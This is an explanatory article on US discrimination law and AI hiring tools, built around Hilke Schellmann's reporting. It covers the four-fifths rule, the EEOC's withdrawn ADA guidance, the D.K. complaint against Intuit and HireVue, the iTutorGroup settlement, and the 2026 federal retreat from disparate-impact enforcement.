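# Hilke Schellmann on lawsuits and EEOC enforcement over AI hiring tools

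## Schellmann's reporting and why rejected applicants rarely sue

Many employers in the United States use software to sort job applicants before a person looks at them. Some programs rank résumés, while others score recorded video interviews or simple computer games. Federal law bans hiring discrimination whether or not an employer uses software, yet few rejected applicants have sued over these programs. Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter and associate professor of journalism at New York University, has covered the programs since 2018 and offers an explanation for why so few sue. Three episodes show how regulators and courts have responded so far: disability guidance that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued and later withdrew, the agency's settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, and *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company that sells hiring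 software.

Schellmann came to the subject by accident. In late 2017, she took a Lyft to the train station after a conference in Washington and asked the driver about his day. She says in *AI + Hiring*, a podcast from the law firm Orrick, that he told her a "robot" had interviewed him. He had applied to be a baggage handler at a local airport, and a recorded voice had phoned him with three questions. In February 2018, she went to a conference on AI and ethics and heard a speaker who had just left a senior post at the EEOC. The speaker, whom Schellmann does not name, said she was losing sleep over software that measures productivity by counting absences, because the people most often absent are mothers and people with disabilities. An employer using such software could turn both groups away without intending to.

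That April, at her first trade conference on hiring technology, she watched the company HireVue present a video interview that analysed candidates' facial movements and tone of voice. She told Quartz that "it seemed like magic" until she asked about the science and concluded that there was none. Her first article on hiring software ran in The Wall Street Journal in September 2018, according to her New York University profile, *Hilke Schellmann*. In March 2021 she wrote a New York Times opinion piece with Julia Stoyanovich and Alexandra Reeve Givens that called for laws on hiring technology. Keller (2021), in *Op-ed Proposes Measures to Mitigate Bias in the Use of A.I*, describes the piece as an attempt to strengthen a New York City bill on audits of automated assessment tools.

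A four-part podcast and print series for MIT Technology Review followed that summer. The opening article, *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), explained how a system can favour men without any information about sex. LinkedIn's software ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter. Men did both more readily, so the software referred more men for open jobs. LinkedIn removed names, ages, genders and races from the data, but the pattern remained, so in 2018 the company added a second program to correct the first.

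Her book, *The Algorithm*, came out in January 2024. She told Knight Science Journalism that she spoke with more than two hundred people for the book, including vendors, lawyers, applicants and whistleblowers, and tried many of the tools on herself. One tool gave her high marks for English after she spoke to it in German.

Much of what Schellmann has said about the law comes from two undated podcast interviews. In the Orrick interview, she talks about habits that spread "during the pandemic", and the host credits her with work for The New York Times but does not mention the book, so it was probably recorded between 2021 and 2023. In Pioneers of AI, hosted by the technologist Rana el Kaliouby, she describes an eight- or nine-year journey since the Lyft ride, which dates the interview to 2025 or 2026. Her remark in that interview that there has not been "a whole lot of litigation" is therefore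 fairly recent.

### The law a rejected applicant would use

The EEOC enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. Congress created it in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and it receives more than 88,000 complaints a year (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, Associated Press). Title VII of the 1964 Act bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bans disability discrimination and requires employers to make reasonable accommodations.

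Lawyers divide discrimination into two kinds. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer sets its software to reject women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule has the effect of shutting out a protected group without sufficient justification. The absence-counting software would fall under disparate impact. Title VII does not protect parents as such, so a mother would have to argue that the rule rejects women more often than men.

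A disparate impact case under Title VII has traditionally had three steps (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). The applicant first shows a significant statistical disparity and ties it to a specific practice. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If that argument succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

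Employers have long relied on the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures for the first two steps. The guidelines describe how an employer can show that a test with an uneven effect is still job-related and consistent with business necessity. They also contain the four-fifths rule, which says that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often (Fortune, 2019).

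Schellmann gives an example of a hiring rule that looks harmless but isn't. Former heads of talent acquisition at Walmart told her that the company wanted to hire people who would stay longer in its stores. A survey had found that employees with a friend or acquaintance at the store stayed longer. In a pilot, asking applicants whether they knew someone at the store predicted retention very well. But when the team checked the results by race and gender, it found that most Asian American applicants knew someone at the store and most African American applicants did not.

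She gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply. In the first group, 300 people (60%) have a friend at the store and pass, compared with 150 (30%) in the second. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, well under the 0.8 threshold. The second group would need a 48% pass rate to reach it.

A ratio of 0.5 in groups that large shows a real difference in outcomes and gives an investigator good reason to look harder at the friendship question. It does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The ratio doesn't show intent, so it doesn't prove disparate treatment, and the employer still has its defence. Walmart could have pointed out that the question predicted how long people stay. The dispute would then have been about whether that purpose justified the question, and whether another predictor of retention would have worked as well while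 excluding fewer Black applicants.

The threshold is also crude. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it will often flag practices it shouldn't and miss ones it should. In another invented example, three of five applicants pass in one group and three of ten in the other, so the ratio is again 0.5. If one fewer had passed in the first group and one more in the second, both rates would be 40%. With 5,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 60% and 50%, the ratio is 0.83 and the employer clears the threshold, although a gap that size among so many people is almost certainly not due to chance.

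Schellmann's own complaint about the Guidelines is that employers compare men with women and one race with another but seldom look at combinations. In an invented example with four groups of equal size, the pass rates are 60% for white men, 54% for white women, 54% for Black men and 42% for Black women. The ratios by race and by sex are both 0.84, which is above the threshold, but Black women pass at only 0.70 times the rate of white men.

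When Schellmann tells the Walmart story on Pioneers of AI, she says that US law "makes no difference" between intended and unintended discrimination, but she leaves out that an employer can justify an unintended disparity. The federal government has also moved away from her reading. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. Knappenberger reported that the office would limit disparate impact to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that selection procedures are job-related. The opinion does not bind the courts, but a plaintiff would have a hard time challenging Walmart's friendship question on those terms.

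The EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Rescission would remove the agency's instructions to employers but would not repeal Title VII, so private applicants could still bring disparate impact claims under the statute.

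### Jared, Thomas and softball

Schellmann describes résumé screeners that reward traits irrelevant to the job. An employment lawyer examined one that based its predictions on the name Jared and having played high-school lacrosse. Another treated the name Thomas as a sign of success. A third gave more points for the word "baseball" than for "softball", though the job had nothing to do with either. Others picked out "Syria" and "Canada", or "Africa" and "African American".

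According to Schellmann, an employer gives the software the résumés of people who are doing well in the job, and the software finds what they have in common. If several of them happen to be called Thomas, the software uses the name as a predictor of success. She presents this as the likely cause, since neither she nor the lawyers saw it happen.

The examples differ considerably in how well they could support a discrimination claim in court. A preference for the name Thomas is absurd and favours men, but few applicants would lose a job over one first name. Baseball and softball divide American applicants roughly by sex, so a screener that scores them differently could produce a measurable disparity. Scoring the words "African American" comes close to scoring race itself.

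These stories are hard to verify because they come largely from employment lawyers who, Schellmann says in the Orrick interview, have signed non-disclosure agreements and cannot name the vendors or the companies. Outsiders cannot check which product was at fault or whether the vendor fixed it. Some of these screeners may never have rejected anyone. In HR Brew's *Talent leaders should approach AI-powered hiring tools with skepticism, warns one author*, she explains that large companies call the lawyers in during a pilot phase, so an employer may have dropped a faulty tool before relying on it. The Jared story was also circulating before her book. Rieke and Bogen (2018) had already cited it in *Help Wanted*, a report for the research group Upturn.

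Schellmann names some of her sources, but not the products they reviewed. She told Quartz that Matthew Scherer, a former employment lawyer, thought none of the tools he had examined was ready for use. John Scott of the consultancy APTMetrics looked at five résumé screeners and found problems in all five. Ken Willner, another former employment lawyer, found troubling variables in about a quarter of those he reviewed. These proportions come from a few reviewers' own caseloads, so they are weak evidence about the market as a whole, but the reviewers worked separately and kept finding similar faults. Willner added that, in his experience, the bias was found only when a customer hired an outside auditor, never by the vendor.

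Public testing supports part of this account. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* described tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on repeated attempts, with little or no explanation of the scores. The tests showed that the scoring was unreliable and opaque, but not that either platform disadvantaged a protected group, which a plaintiff would need to show.

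### Why the cases do not come

Confidential audits help explain why so few applicants sue. Only people working for the company that was considering buying a screener know that it favoured baseball, and they have promised not to disclose this, so the applicant sees only a rejection email.

Schellmann gives three reasons why rejected applicants rarely sue. The first is that applicants upload a résumé to LinkedIn or Indeed without realising that software may have scored it, so they are unlikely to complain about the scoring.

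Even applicants who suspect that a program rejected them cannot see what it measured. Schellmann contrasts this with an older physical test in which a would-be firefighter carries 200 pounds from one point to another. That candidate knows what the employer is asking for and can argue about whether the job demands it. A candidate who plays a computer game or answers recorded questions on camera lacks the information to make that argument. Vendors do little to help. In 2021, ZipRecruiter's chief executive told MIT Technology Review that the company classified applicants by 64 types of information, but he declined to give details, citing intellectual property.

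Her last reason is that applicants find it hard to show harm. Everyone who looks for work gets rejected, she says, and in court "just being rejected is really often not enough". She is right about the difficulty, but it usually lies in connecting the rejection to the software and to a protected trait. A refusal to hire is itself a harm, and the first one that Title VII lists. In the invented Walmart example, a Black applicant who failed the friendship question would know only about her own rejection. The employer or the vendor would have the 60% and 30% rates, and without them she could not take the first step of a disparate impact case.

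Government data would not fill the gap. Larger employers must report the sex and race of their workers to the EEOC each year, but the forms do not cover rejected applicants or the stage at which they were rejected. Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the commission voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending even this collection.

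The same opacity could hurt an employer if a case reached court. Schellmann says some vendors do not know what their own models score. She asks employers to imagine answering "I don't know" when a judge asks why one person got the job and another did not. She expected disabled applicants to bring many of the early lawsuits, and she understood the common view to be that the employer would be liable rather than the vendor.

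### No duty to work, and a database

Schellmann says nearly everyone is surprised to learn that no general rule in the United States requires a hiring tool to work. Her example is an employer who asks every applicant to choose between New York's baseball teams, the Yankees and the Mets, and hires only Mets fans. The question has no bearing on the job, but she says the employer may ask it as long as the answers do not divide applicants by race, sex or another protected trait.

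Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, makes the law sound more demanding than Schellmann does. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that under the Civil Rights Act, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Schellmann's account is more exact. In a disparate impact case, the employer has to answer that question only after someone has shown an uneven effect, so the employer never has to answer it for a useless tool that rejects every group at the same rate. Schellmann told Publishers Weekly in *Getting Hired in the AI Age* (2023) that she had seen no evidence that the tools pick the most qualified candidates. If she is right, many people may have lost jobs to software that was ineffective but not discriminatory, which leaves them without a discrimination claim.

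Schellmann proposes a public database in which vendors would have to prove that their tools work before employers rely on them. She would also like companies to share their failures so that the next buyer does not repeat them. In 2024 she added that lawmakers should require transparency about training data and technical reports, and that government agencies should test the tools themselves.

Such a database would directly address the lack of any requirement that the tools work, and it would give applicants and their lawyers information about what a tool measures. Its value would depend largely on what counts as proof. Schellmann's own *Auditors Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There’s No Easy Fix* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) found that audits can overlook some kinds of bias and may be unable to verify that a tool picks the best candidates. A vendor that reported only a four-fifths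 ratio would prove very little. Each entry would also describe the product in general, while a disparate impact claim concerns what happened to one employer's applicants. Unless employers had to tell applicants which tool had scored them, a rejected applicant would not know which entry to look up.

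## The EEOC's disability guidance and its withdrawal

A useless hiring test is often lawful, but one that rejects someone because of a disability is harder to defend legally. Schellmann reported on this problem before the EEOC issued any advice about it. On 21 July 2021, MIT Technology Review published *Disability rights advocates are worried about discrimination in AI hiring tools*, which she wrote with Sheridan Wall, and a podcast episode on the same subject. Vendors such as Pymetrics and Arctic Shores sell simple computer games that supposedly reveal an applicant's traits, and claim the games limit bias. According to a summary by the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ), the reporters found that disabled job seekers can have particular difficulty with these games, and that the EEOC had yet to act.

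One game that Schellmann tried requires players to hit the space bar as fast as they can. In a January 2024 interview with SuperDataScience, she says she played it with Henry Claypool, who has a disability, and he asked whether an employer would reject someone who couldn't press the key quickly. She tells what is evidently the same story in *How AI is shaping the job market*, Masters of Scale's transcript of her Pioneers of AI interview, and describes the other player as quadriplegic. She does not give his score or name an employer that rejected anyone over the game, so the story suggests a risk but does not prove discrimination. Claypool later worked with Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) on *Screened Out*, a report on how digital hiring assessments affect disabled workers.

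Employers usually reply that a disabled applicant can ask for an accommodation. Schellmann objects that applicants don't know what a game will demand until they have started it. She says in Rocket-Hire's *Spirits in the empirical world* that some also fear asking will put them on a second pile that nobody reads. Vocational counsellors told her that they had phoned and emailed large companies on behalf of deaf clients who needed help with video interviews, and had never heard back. The counsellors had to sign each question, wait for the answer and translate it into English, and they ran out of time after two questions. She doesn't name the counsellors or the companies, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

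### What the EEOC told employers

The EEOC launched an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness in October 2021, according to the National Law Review. On 12 May 2022 it published *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software*, a set of questions and answers for employers with 15 or more staff. The document describes three common ways an employer's use of software could violate the ADA.

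An employer could fail to provide a reasonable accommodation, which is a change to usual practice that helps a disabled person apply for a job or do it. Applicants can request one without using the legal term, just by telling the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult. The employer may ask for medical evidence if the disability isn't obvious. If the evidence supports the request, the employer must offer another format or a more accurate test, unless this would cause significant difficulty or expense. For example, someone with limited use of their hands might answer a timed keyboard test aloud. By the same reasoning, an applicant who cannot hit the space bar quickly could ask for a different test of what the game is supposed to measure.

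An employer could also screen out a qualified person. A person is screened out when a disability lowers their performance on a selection criterion, or prevents them from meeting it, and they lose a job opportunity as a result. This is unlawful if the person could do the essential parts of the job, with a reasonable accommodation where the law requires one. One of the EEOC's examples is a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment, including a person who stopped work for medical treatment. Another is a memory game with a pass mark of 90%, which a blind applicant with an excellent memory may fail because she cannot see the screen.

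To bring a screen-out claim, an applicant must show that a criterion screens out, or tends to screen out, a single disabled person or a class of disabled people. The employer can then defend the criterion as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but must also show that a reasonable accommodation would not solve the problem. The EEOC gives the example of an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder who scores badly on a test of ignoring distractions. The score might correctly predict trouble in a noisy office and still be a poor reason to reject someone who could work well with noise-cancelling headphones.

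The third violation is using software that asks applicants questions likely to reveal a disability, or seeks information about their health, before making a conditional job offer. This rule also protects applicants without disabilities. A personality test is allowed to ask whether friends describe the applicant as optimistic, because that isn't a medical question. But if an applicant with major depression is rejected because of her answer, she may still have a screen-out claim.

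An employer remains responsible when it buys the software from a vendor. The EEOC advised that if an applicant tells the vendor about a medical problem and the vendor does nothing, the employer will probably be liable even if it didn't know the applicant had told the vendor. This supports the view Schellmann reported, that employers would be liable. It does not settle whether an applicant can also sue the vendor, which is the central question in *Mobley v. Workday*.

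The Justice Department issued a shorter companion document, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, because it enforces the ADA against state and local government employers. The document warned, for example, that a county using facial and voice analysis might screen out qualified people with autism or speech impairments. Neither document had the force of law, and the EEOC said its own applied existing rules and did not set new policy.

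In the Rocket-Hire interview, Schellmann recalls an EEOC lawyer telling her, "we don't care if the tool works or not." That fits her Yankees and Mets example, but the two documents show that it is too simple for disability cases. The Justice Department explained that a test must measure the relevant skill and not an applicant's impaired sight, speech or hand movement, unless the employer means to test those. The memory game does not work for a blind player, and that failure is the basis of the player's claim.

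### A fair average can hide an unlawful rejection

The EEOC explained that vendors who advertise a tool as "bias-free" typically mean they have taken steps against uneven results by race, sex or another trait that Title VII covers. A vendor may compare the average scores of different groups and adjust the tool until the gap shrinks. It usually cannot do the same for disability, because it does not know which of the people it tested are disabled. Even if it did, comparing group scores would not settle an ADA claim.

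Suppose 950 non-disabled and 50 disabled applicants play the memory game. Half of the non-disabled applicants pass. Two of the disabled applicants are blind and both fail, while 24 of the other 48 pass. The pass rate among disabled applicants is 24 / 50 = 48%, and the ratio of the two groups' pass rates is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96. This is well above the four-fifths threshold, yet the game rejects every blind person who plays it. Dividing the applicants by type of disability would reveal this problem, but would not help with conditions that affect each person differently, such as speech impediments, where the software may recognize the speech of one person but not another.

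Schellmann says that disabled people seldom appear in the data that vendors use to build their tools. One reason, according to the Justice Department, is that some tools compare applicants with an employer's current successful staff, and employers have historically excluded disabled people from many jobs. On Pioneers of AI, Schellmann says of the resulting bias, "We don't even actually check for that." In the Rocket-Hire interview, she says more cautiously that companies often test only for race and gender.

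More checking would catch some faults, such as a game that does not work with a screen reader. More data would help less than Schellmann's first criticism suggests. A vendor could add thousands of blind people to its data, and the next blind applicant would still be unable to see the game. Schellmann recognises part of this difficulty, and told Quartz that a system that looks for statistical patterns cannot adequately represent the individual ways people experience a disability. Even with some autistic people in its data, the software may still judge another autistic person unfairly.

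The EEOC's advice therefore relied less on statistics. It encouraged employers to choose tools that directly measure the abilities a job requires. It also suggested telling applicants beforehand what a tool measures and how, and which disabilities might lower the score. If employers had followed that suggestion, applicants would have known about the space bar before the game began.

### Broken links

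The guidance stayed on the EEOC's website for less than three years. After Andrea Lucas became acting chair in January 2025, the agency removed it, along with a sheet of tips for workers and a document on AI and Title VII. The pages probably came down in late January, because the law firm K&L Gates sent clients *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025), an alert about the reversal of federal AI guidance, on 31 January. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) listed the missing documents on 21 February.

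Cooley attributes the removal to President Trump's early executive actions on AI. HR Dive likewise cites his cancellation of President Biden's instructions on civil rights and AI, and an order reducing government oversight of AI. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) instead links the removal to Lucas's promise to comply with an order against disparate impact enforcement. But Trump signed that order in April 2025, so it cannot explain a removal that Cooley had reported in February. The order would also be an odd reason to withdraw the ADA document, since a screen-out claim does not depend on a disparity between groups. The EEOC does not appear to have published an explanation.

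When the National Law Review checked the site in 2026, one page titled "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" remained, with a YouTube video and broken links. The Justice Department's companion document was still online on 1 July 2026 and referred readers to the missing EEOC guidance. The department had withdrawn 11 other ADA documents in March 2025, but those covered businesses' duties to customers under Title III, according to LexBlog's *DOJ Withdraws 11 Pieces of Americans with Disabilities Act Title III Guidance* (2025).

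The legal duties have not changed, because the ADA itself prohibits criteria that unlawfully screen out disabled people and requires reasonable accommodations. Speaking about the EEOC's Title VII document, Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that such guidance only explained existing law.

Applicants have lost a plain explanation of what to do. The guidance said they could ask a vendor for an accommodation, or request a new assessment after a poor score. It also said they generally have 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 days if a state or local discrimination law also covers the employer. Those deadlines are short for applicants who don't yet know that software scored them.

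### D.K. and the missing subtitles

In the Orrick interview, Schellmann said about disabled applicants that "there might be a lot of lawsuits coming down the pike". A moment later she was more cautious and expected "some litigation". She based this partly on gaps in the training data and on games whose tasks seem unrelated to the job.

On 19 March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and the vendor HireVue on behalf of a deaf Pawnee woman known as D.K. The complaint, which raises several of these issues, is an administrative charge with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC, not yet a lawsuit. They filed it 218 days after Intuit rejected D.K., which is past the 180-day limit but within the 300-day limit that applies where a state law also covers the employer.

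In the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. alleges that she had worked five tax seasons at Intuit and received a bonus every year. Before she applied for promotion to seasonal manager in spring 2024, she had warned the head of the company's accessibility team about HireVue's interviews. Intuit asked her to record a HireVue interview, and she requested human captioning to follow the spoken questions. According to the complaint, Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles, but she found no such option. She relied on Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. After rejecting her, Intuit sent feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

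The ACLU's two main disability claims are that Intuit and HireVue denied her a reasonable accommodation, and that HireVue's software probably screened her out by transcribing her speech badly and then scoring the faulty transcript. In the complaint, the ACLU also alleges race discrimination and argues that HireVue is liable as an employment agency, as Intuit's agent and as an indirect employer.

Both companies say the complaint is entirely without merit. Intuit told HR Dive that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment" in this interview.

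Friedman's reply addresses the weakest part of the case. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, but it does not show that HireVue's system was one of them. D.K. inferred from the return address and generic wording of the feedback email that software had analysed her answers. If Friedman is right, the claim about faulty transcripts fails. The captioning claim does not depend on AI, because D.K. needed to understand the questions whether a person or a program judged her answers.

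Schellmann does not appear to have commented on the complaint, but she described the same possible fault in the SuperDataScience interview, more than a year before the ACLU filed the complaint. She said HireVue's AI made predictions from the words candidates used, and asked whether that was fair to people with speech disabilities if the transcription missed some of what they said.

Neither agency appears to have announced a decision by early December 2026. Other disability allegations include claims about hiring tools from the consultancy Aon, reported by the Daily Dot, and a disability claim in Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. That is enough to support Schellmann's cautious prediction of "some litigation", but it is not "a lot of lawsuits".

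D.K. was also unusually well placed to complain. She knew before the interview that Intuit used HireVue and that its subtitles were incomplete, and she had learned from her years at the company how to request an accommodation. She also received written feedback that she could show to a lawyer. An outside applicant with the same disability might have received only the automated rejection.

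## The iTutorGroup settlement and federal enforcement since

Wendy Pincus applied in early 2020 to teach English online for iTutorGroup, three linked companies that hired tutors in the United States for students in China. According to the EEOC's complaint, which HR Dive summarised, she gave her real date of birth and iTutorGroup rejected her immediately. About a day later she applied again with a more recent date of birth but otherwise the same details, and the company offered her an interview.

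Pincus went to the EEOC, which tried to negotiate with iTutorGroup and then sued under the ADEA on 5 May 2022. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The job required only a bachelor's degree, according to the law firm Duane Morris, and the application form asked for a date of birth. The cut-offs would also have treated a 57-year-old woman worse than a 57-year-old man, but the EEOC sued only over age.

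iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, the EEOC announced in September 2023. Shared equally among 200 people, that would be $1,825 each before tax, half of it as back pay and half as compensation. The actual amounts depended on how many of the rejected applicants came forward and how the EEOC chose to divide the money.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), a settlement that a judge can enforce, sets out the other terms. iTutorGroup may not screen US applicants by age or sex, or ask for a date of birth before making a job offer, although it may ask whether someone is over 18. The company told the court it had stopped recruiting tutors in the United States and had no plans to resume, and most of its remaining duties begin only if it does. It would then have to invite everyone it had allegedly rejected because of age in March and April 2020 to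 reapply, interview those who did, and explain each rejection to the EEOC. Staff involved in hiring would need four hours of training. The decree runs until at least September 2028.

The company denied every allegation and never admitted any of them. It argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the ADEA does not protect. The docket published with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the two sides planned to gather evidence on the tutors' status first and the software's rejections second. They settled before reaching the second stage, and Judge Pamela Chen approved the agreement without making any findings. The age rule therefore remains an allegation, though Pincus's two applications are strong evidence for it.

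### The "first AI case" label

The settlement quickly became known as a landmark for AI. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called it the agency's first case of AI discrimination in hiring. Verdict (2023) reported an allegation that iTutorGroup had deliberately trained its AI to reject people above a certain age.

The EEOC had not alleged that the software was trained on data. Its complaint did not expressly mention AI or machine learning, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The software only had to compare a date of birth with a fixed limit, which a recruiter could do with a spreadsheet filter.

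The EEOC encouraged the AI label when it sued. Its chair, Charlotte Burrows, called the case an example of why the agency had started its AI initiative. Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* quotes her as adding, "Even when technology automates the discrimination, the employer is still responsible." However, the agency's press release about the settlement did not describe it as an AI case.

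Burrows's point about responsibility is the best argument that the case matters. The ADEA has no exception for decisions made by software, and an employer that programs a computer to reject older people is in the same position as one that tells a receptionist to throw away their applications. Seyfarth Shaw, which represents employers, accepts this and warns clients that "The technology forced me to discriminate" will never work as a defence. The settlement illustrates the principle but sets no precedent, because the court did not rule on it.

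The label is still misleading about what the EEOC has shown it can do. The remedy was largely to stop asking for dates of birth, which would do little about a program that had learned to favor younger applicants based on other details in their résumés. The decree also does not require anyone to audit the software.

### What two applications can prove

Pincus changed only her date of birth and got a different result, which suggested that her age had caused the rejection. The alleged rule was also explicit, so the EEOC could treat the case as disparate treatment and did not need to compare pass rates. An employer can defend an explicit age limit only on narrow grounds, such as showing that the job requires it, and it is hard to see why teaching English online would require a woman to be under 55. iTutorGroup's better defence was that the ADEA did not cover its tutors.

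The same experiment might reveal nothing about a learned model. Suppose an employer trains a screener on the résumés of its best staff, most of whom are under 40. The screener never receives a date of birth, but it does see graduation years and career lengths. A 57-year-old applicant scores 68 when the pass mark is 70, and scores 68 again when she reapplies with a false date of birth. If she then removes her graduation year and scores 71, she has found something useful, but she would see only two rejections and one acceptance, and wouldn't know how much the year had counted or why.

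One success might also be luck, since the platforms Privacy International tested were so inconsistent. A convincing test would need many pairs, or access to the model and its records.

Even then, the applicant would have shown an uneven effect but not intent. The employer could truthfully say it never told the software to consider age. Under the ADEA, it could also defend that effect by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the two sides would have to argue about whether a recent degree counts as such a factor.

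Schellmann does not appear to have discussed iTutorGroup in her interviews, but she has described the harder kind of case. On Pioneers of AI, she says some companies hide names, pronouns and addresses from their software, but that bias can still enter through details that seem neutral. Hiding the date of birth from the invented screener fails for the same reason.

The settlement also leaves open who is liable when an employer uses a vendor's software. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup as an employer and alleged that the company had programmed the software itself. No outside vendor was a defendant, so neither the complaint nor the decree helps an applicant who wants to sue one.

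### Few investigations

"We haven't seen a lot of investigations in the space," Schellmann says on the same podcast. She blames this on the same opacity that keeps applicants from suing.

Nobody outside the EEOC can check the number directly, because federal law requires the agency to keep charges confidential. The public can see only lawsuits, settlements and the charges that complainants choose to announce, and on that evidence she is right. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have brought its own case against an employer or vendor over a hiring tool that uses machine learning.

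Federal agencies did act against simpler technology. Seyfarth Shaw reports that in March 2023 the EEOC announced a settlement with the operator of a job-search website whose customers had allegedly posted advertisements discouraging US citizens from applying. The operator agreed to search new postings for terms such as "H1B" or "Visa" near the words "only" or "must". In 2022 and 2023 the Justice Department also settled with 30 employers over their advertisements on a college recruiting platform run by the Georgia Institute of Technology. The advertisements deterred non-citizens who were entitled to apply, and in many cases the platform also blocked those applicants. Penalties totaled more than $1.6 million, an average of roughly $53,000 per employer.

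These cases support Schellmann's explanation. The Georgia Tech investigation began when a lawful permanent resident noticed that a paid internship was open only to US citizens. Pincus could see that the form asked for her date of birth, and she could change it. In each case an applicant could see a criterion to complain about, whereas applicants scored by a learned model usually can't.

Delay is another obstacle besides opacity. Even with such clear evidence, the iTutorGroup case took about three and a half years from the rejections to the settlement. In December 2022 a magistrate judge wrote that the EEOC had taken no action for nearly five months and ordered it to report on its progress. The agency had still not served one of the defendants, a company in Shanghai. Investigating a learned model would require more technical work on top of such delays. Since 2025 the EEOC has also had a reason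 not to pursue these cases that is unrelated to how the software works.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", directing federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) notes that the Justice Department tied its June 2026 opinion to this order. An executive order cannot repeal part of Title VII, but it can influence which cases the government brings.

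The change shows in how the EEOC now treats complaints about hiring software. Seyfarth advises employers that a charge of intentional discrimination that mentions AI, or any other hiring technology, will get priority handling and probably extra attention from the agency's management. It tells them not to worry about the EEOC pursuing a disparate impact claim of the same kind. Pincus's complaint would therefore still interest the agency, but an applicant rejected by the hypothetical résumé screener would probably get no help, even though both tools turn away older people.

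On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion defending this policy on constitutional grounds. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested the opinion, according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* (2026). The office objected to liability for effects alone and argued that the EEOC's guidelines push employers to consider race. For instance, an employer might adjust its hiring by race to stay above the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold.

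The office would keep disparate impact only to "smoke out intentional discrimination", a phrase quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). Few cases about learned models would qualify, because even a gap between groups that is too large to be chance does not show whether the employer wanted it or knew about it.

Pauline Kim and the Columbia law professor Olatunde Johnson dispute the opinion in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the text and purpose of Title VII. Their first objection is strong, because an employer that can justify its practice is not liable for a disparity alone. The office's worry about pressure is more plausible, since an employer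 may prefer changing its numbers to paying for a trial. But an employer can also drop a useless criterion, such as points for baseball, without considering any applicant's race or sex.

Lucas welcomed the opinion, and the EEOC has continued to withdraw older guidance. On 30 June it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

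The criminal-history advice shows that the EEOC's new priorities exclude some crude filters as well as opaque AI. A filter that rejects everyone with a conviction is as simple as iTutorGroup's alleged rule and as easy to detect, but it doesn't use a protected trait, so a challenge would normally rest on its uneven effect by race. An employer that deliberately used a sophisticated model to exclude a protected group could still face an investigation.

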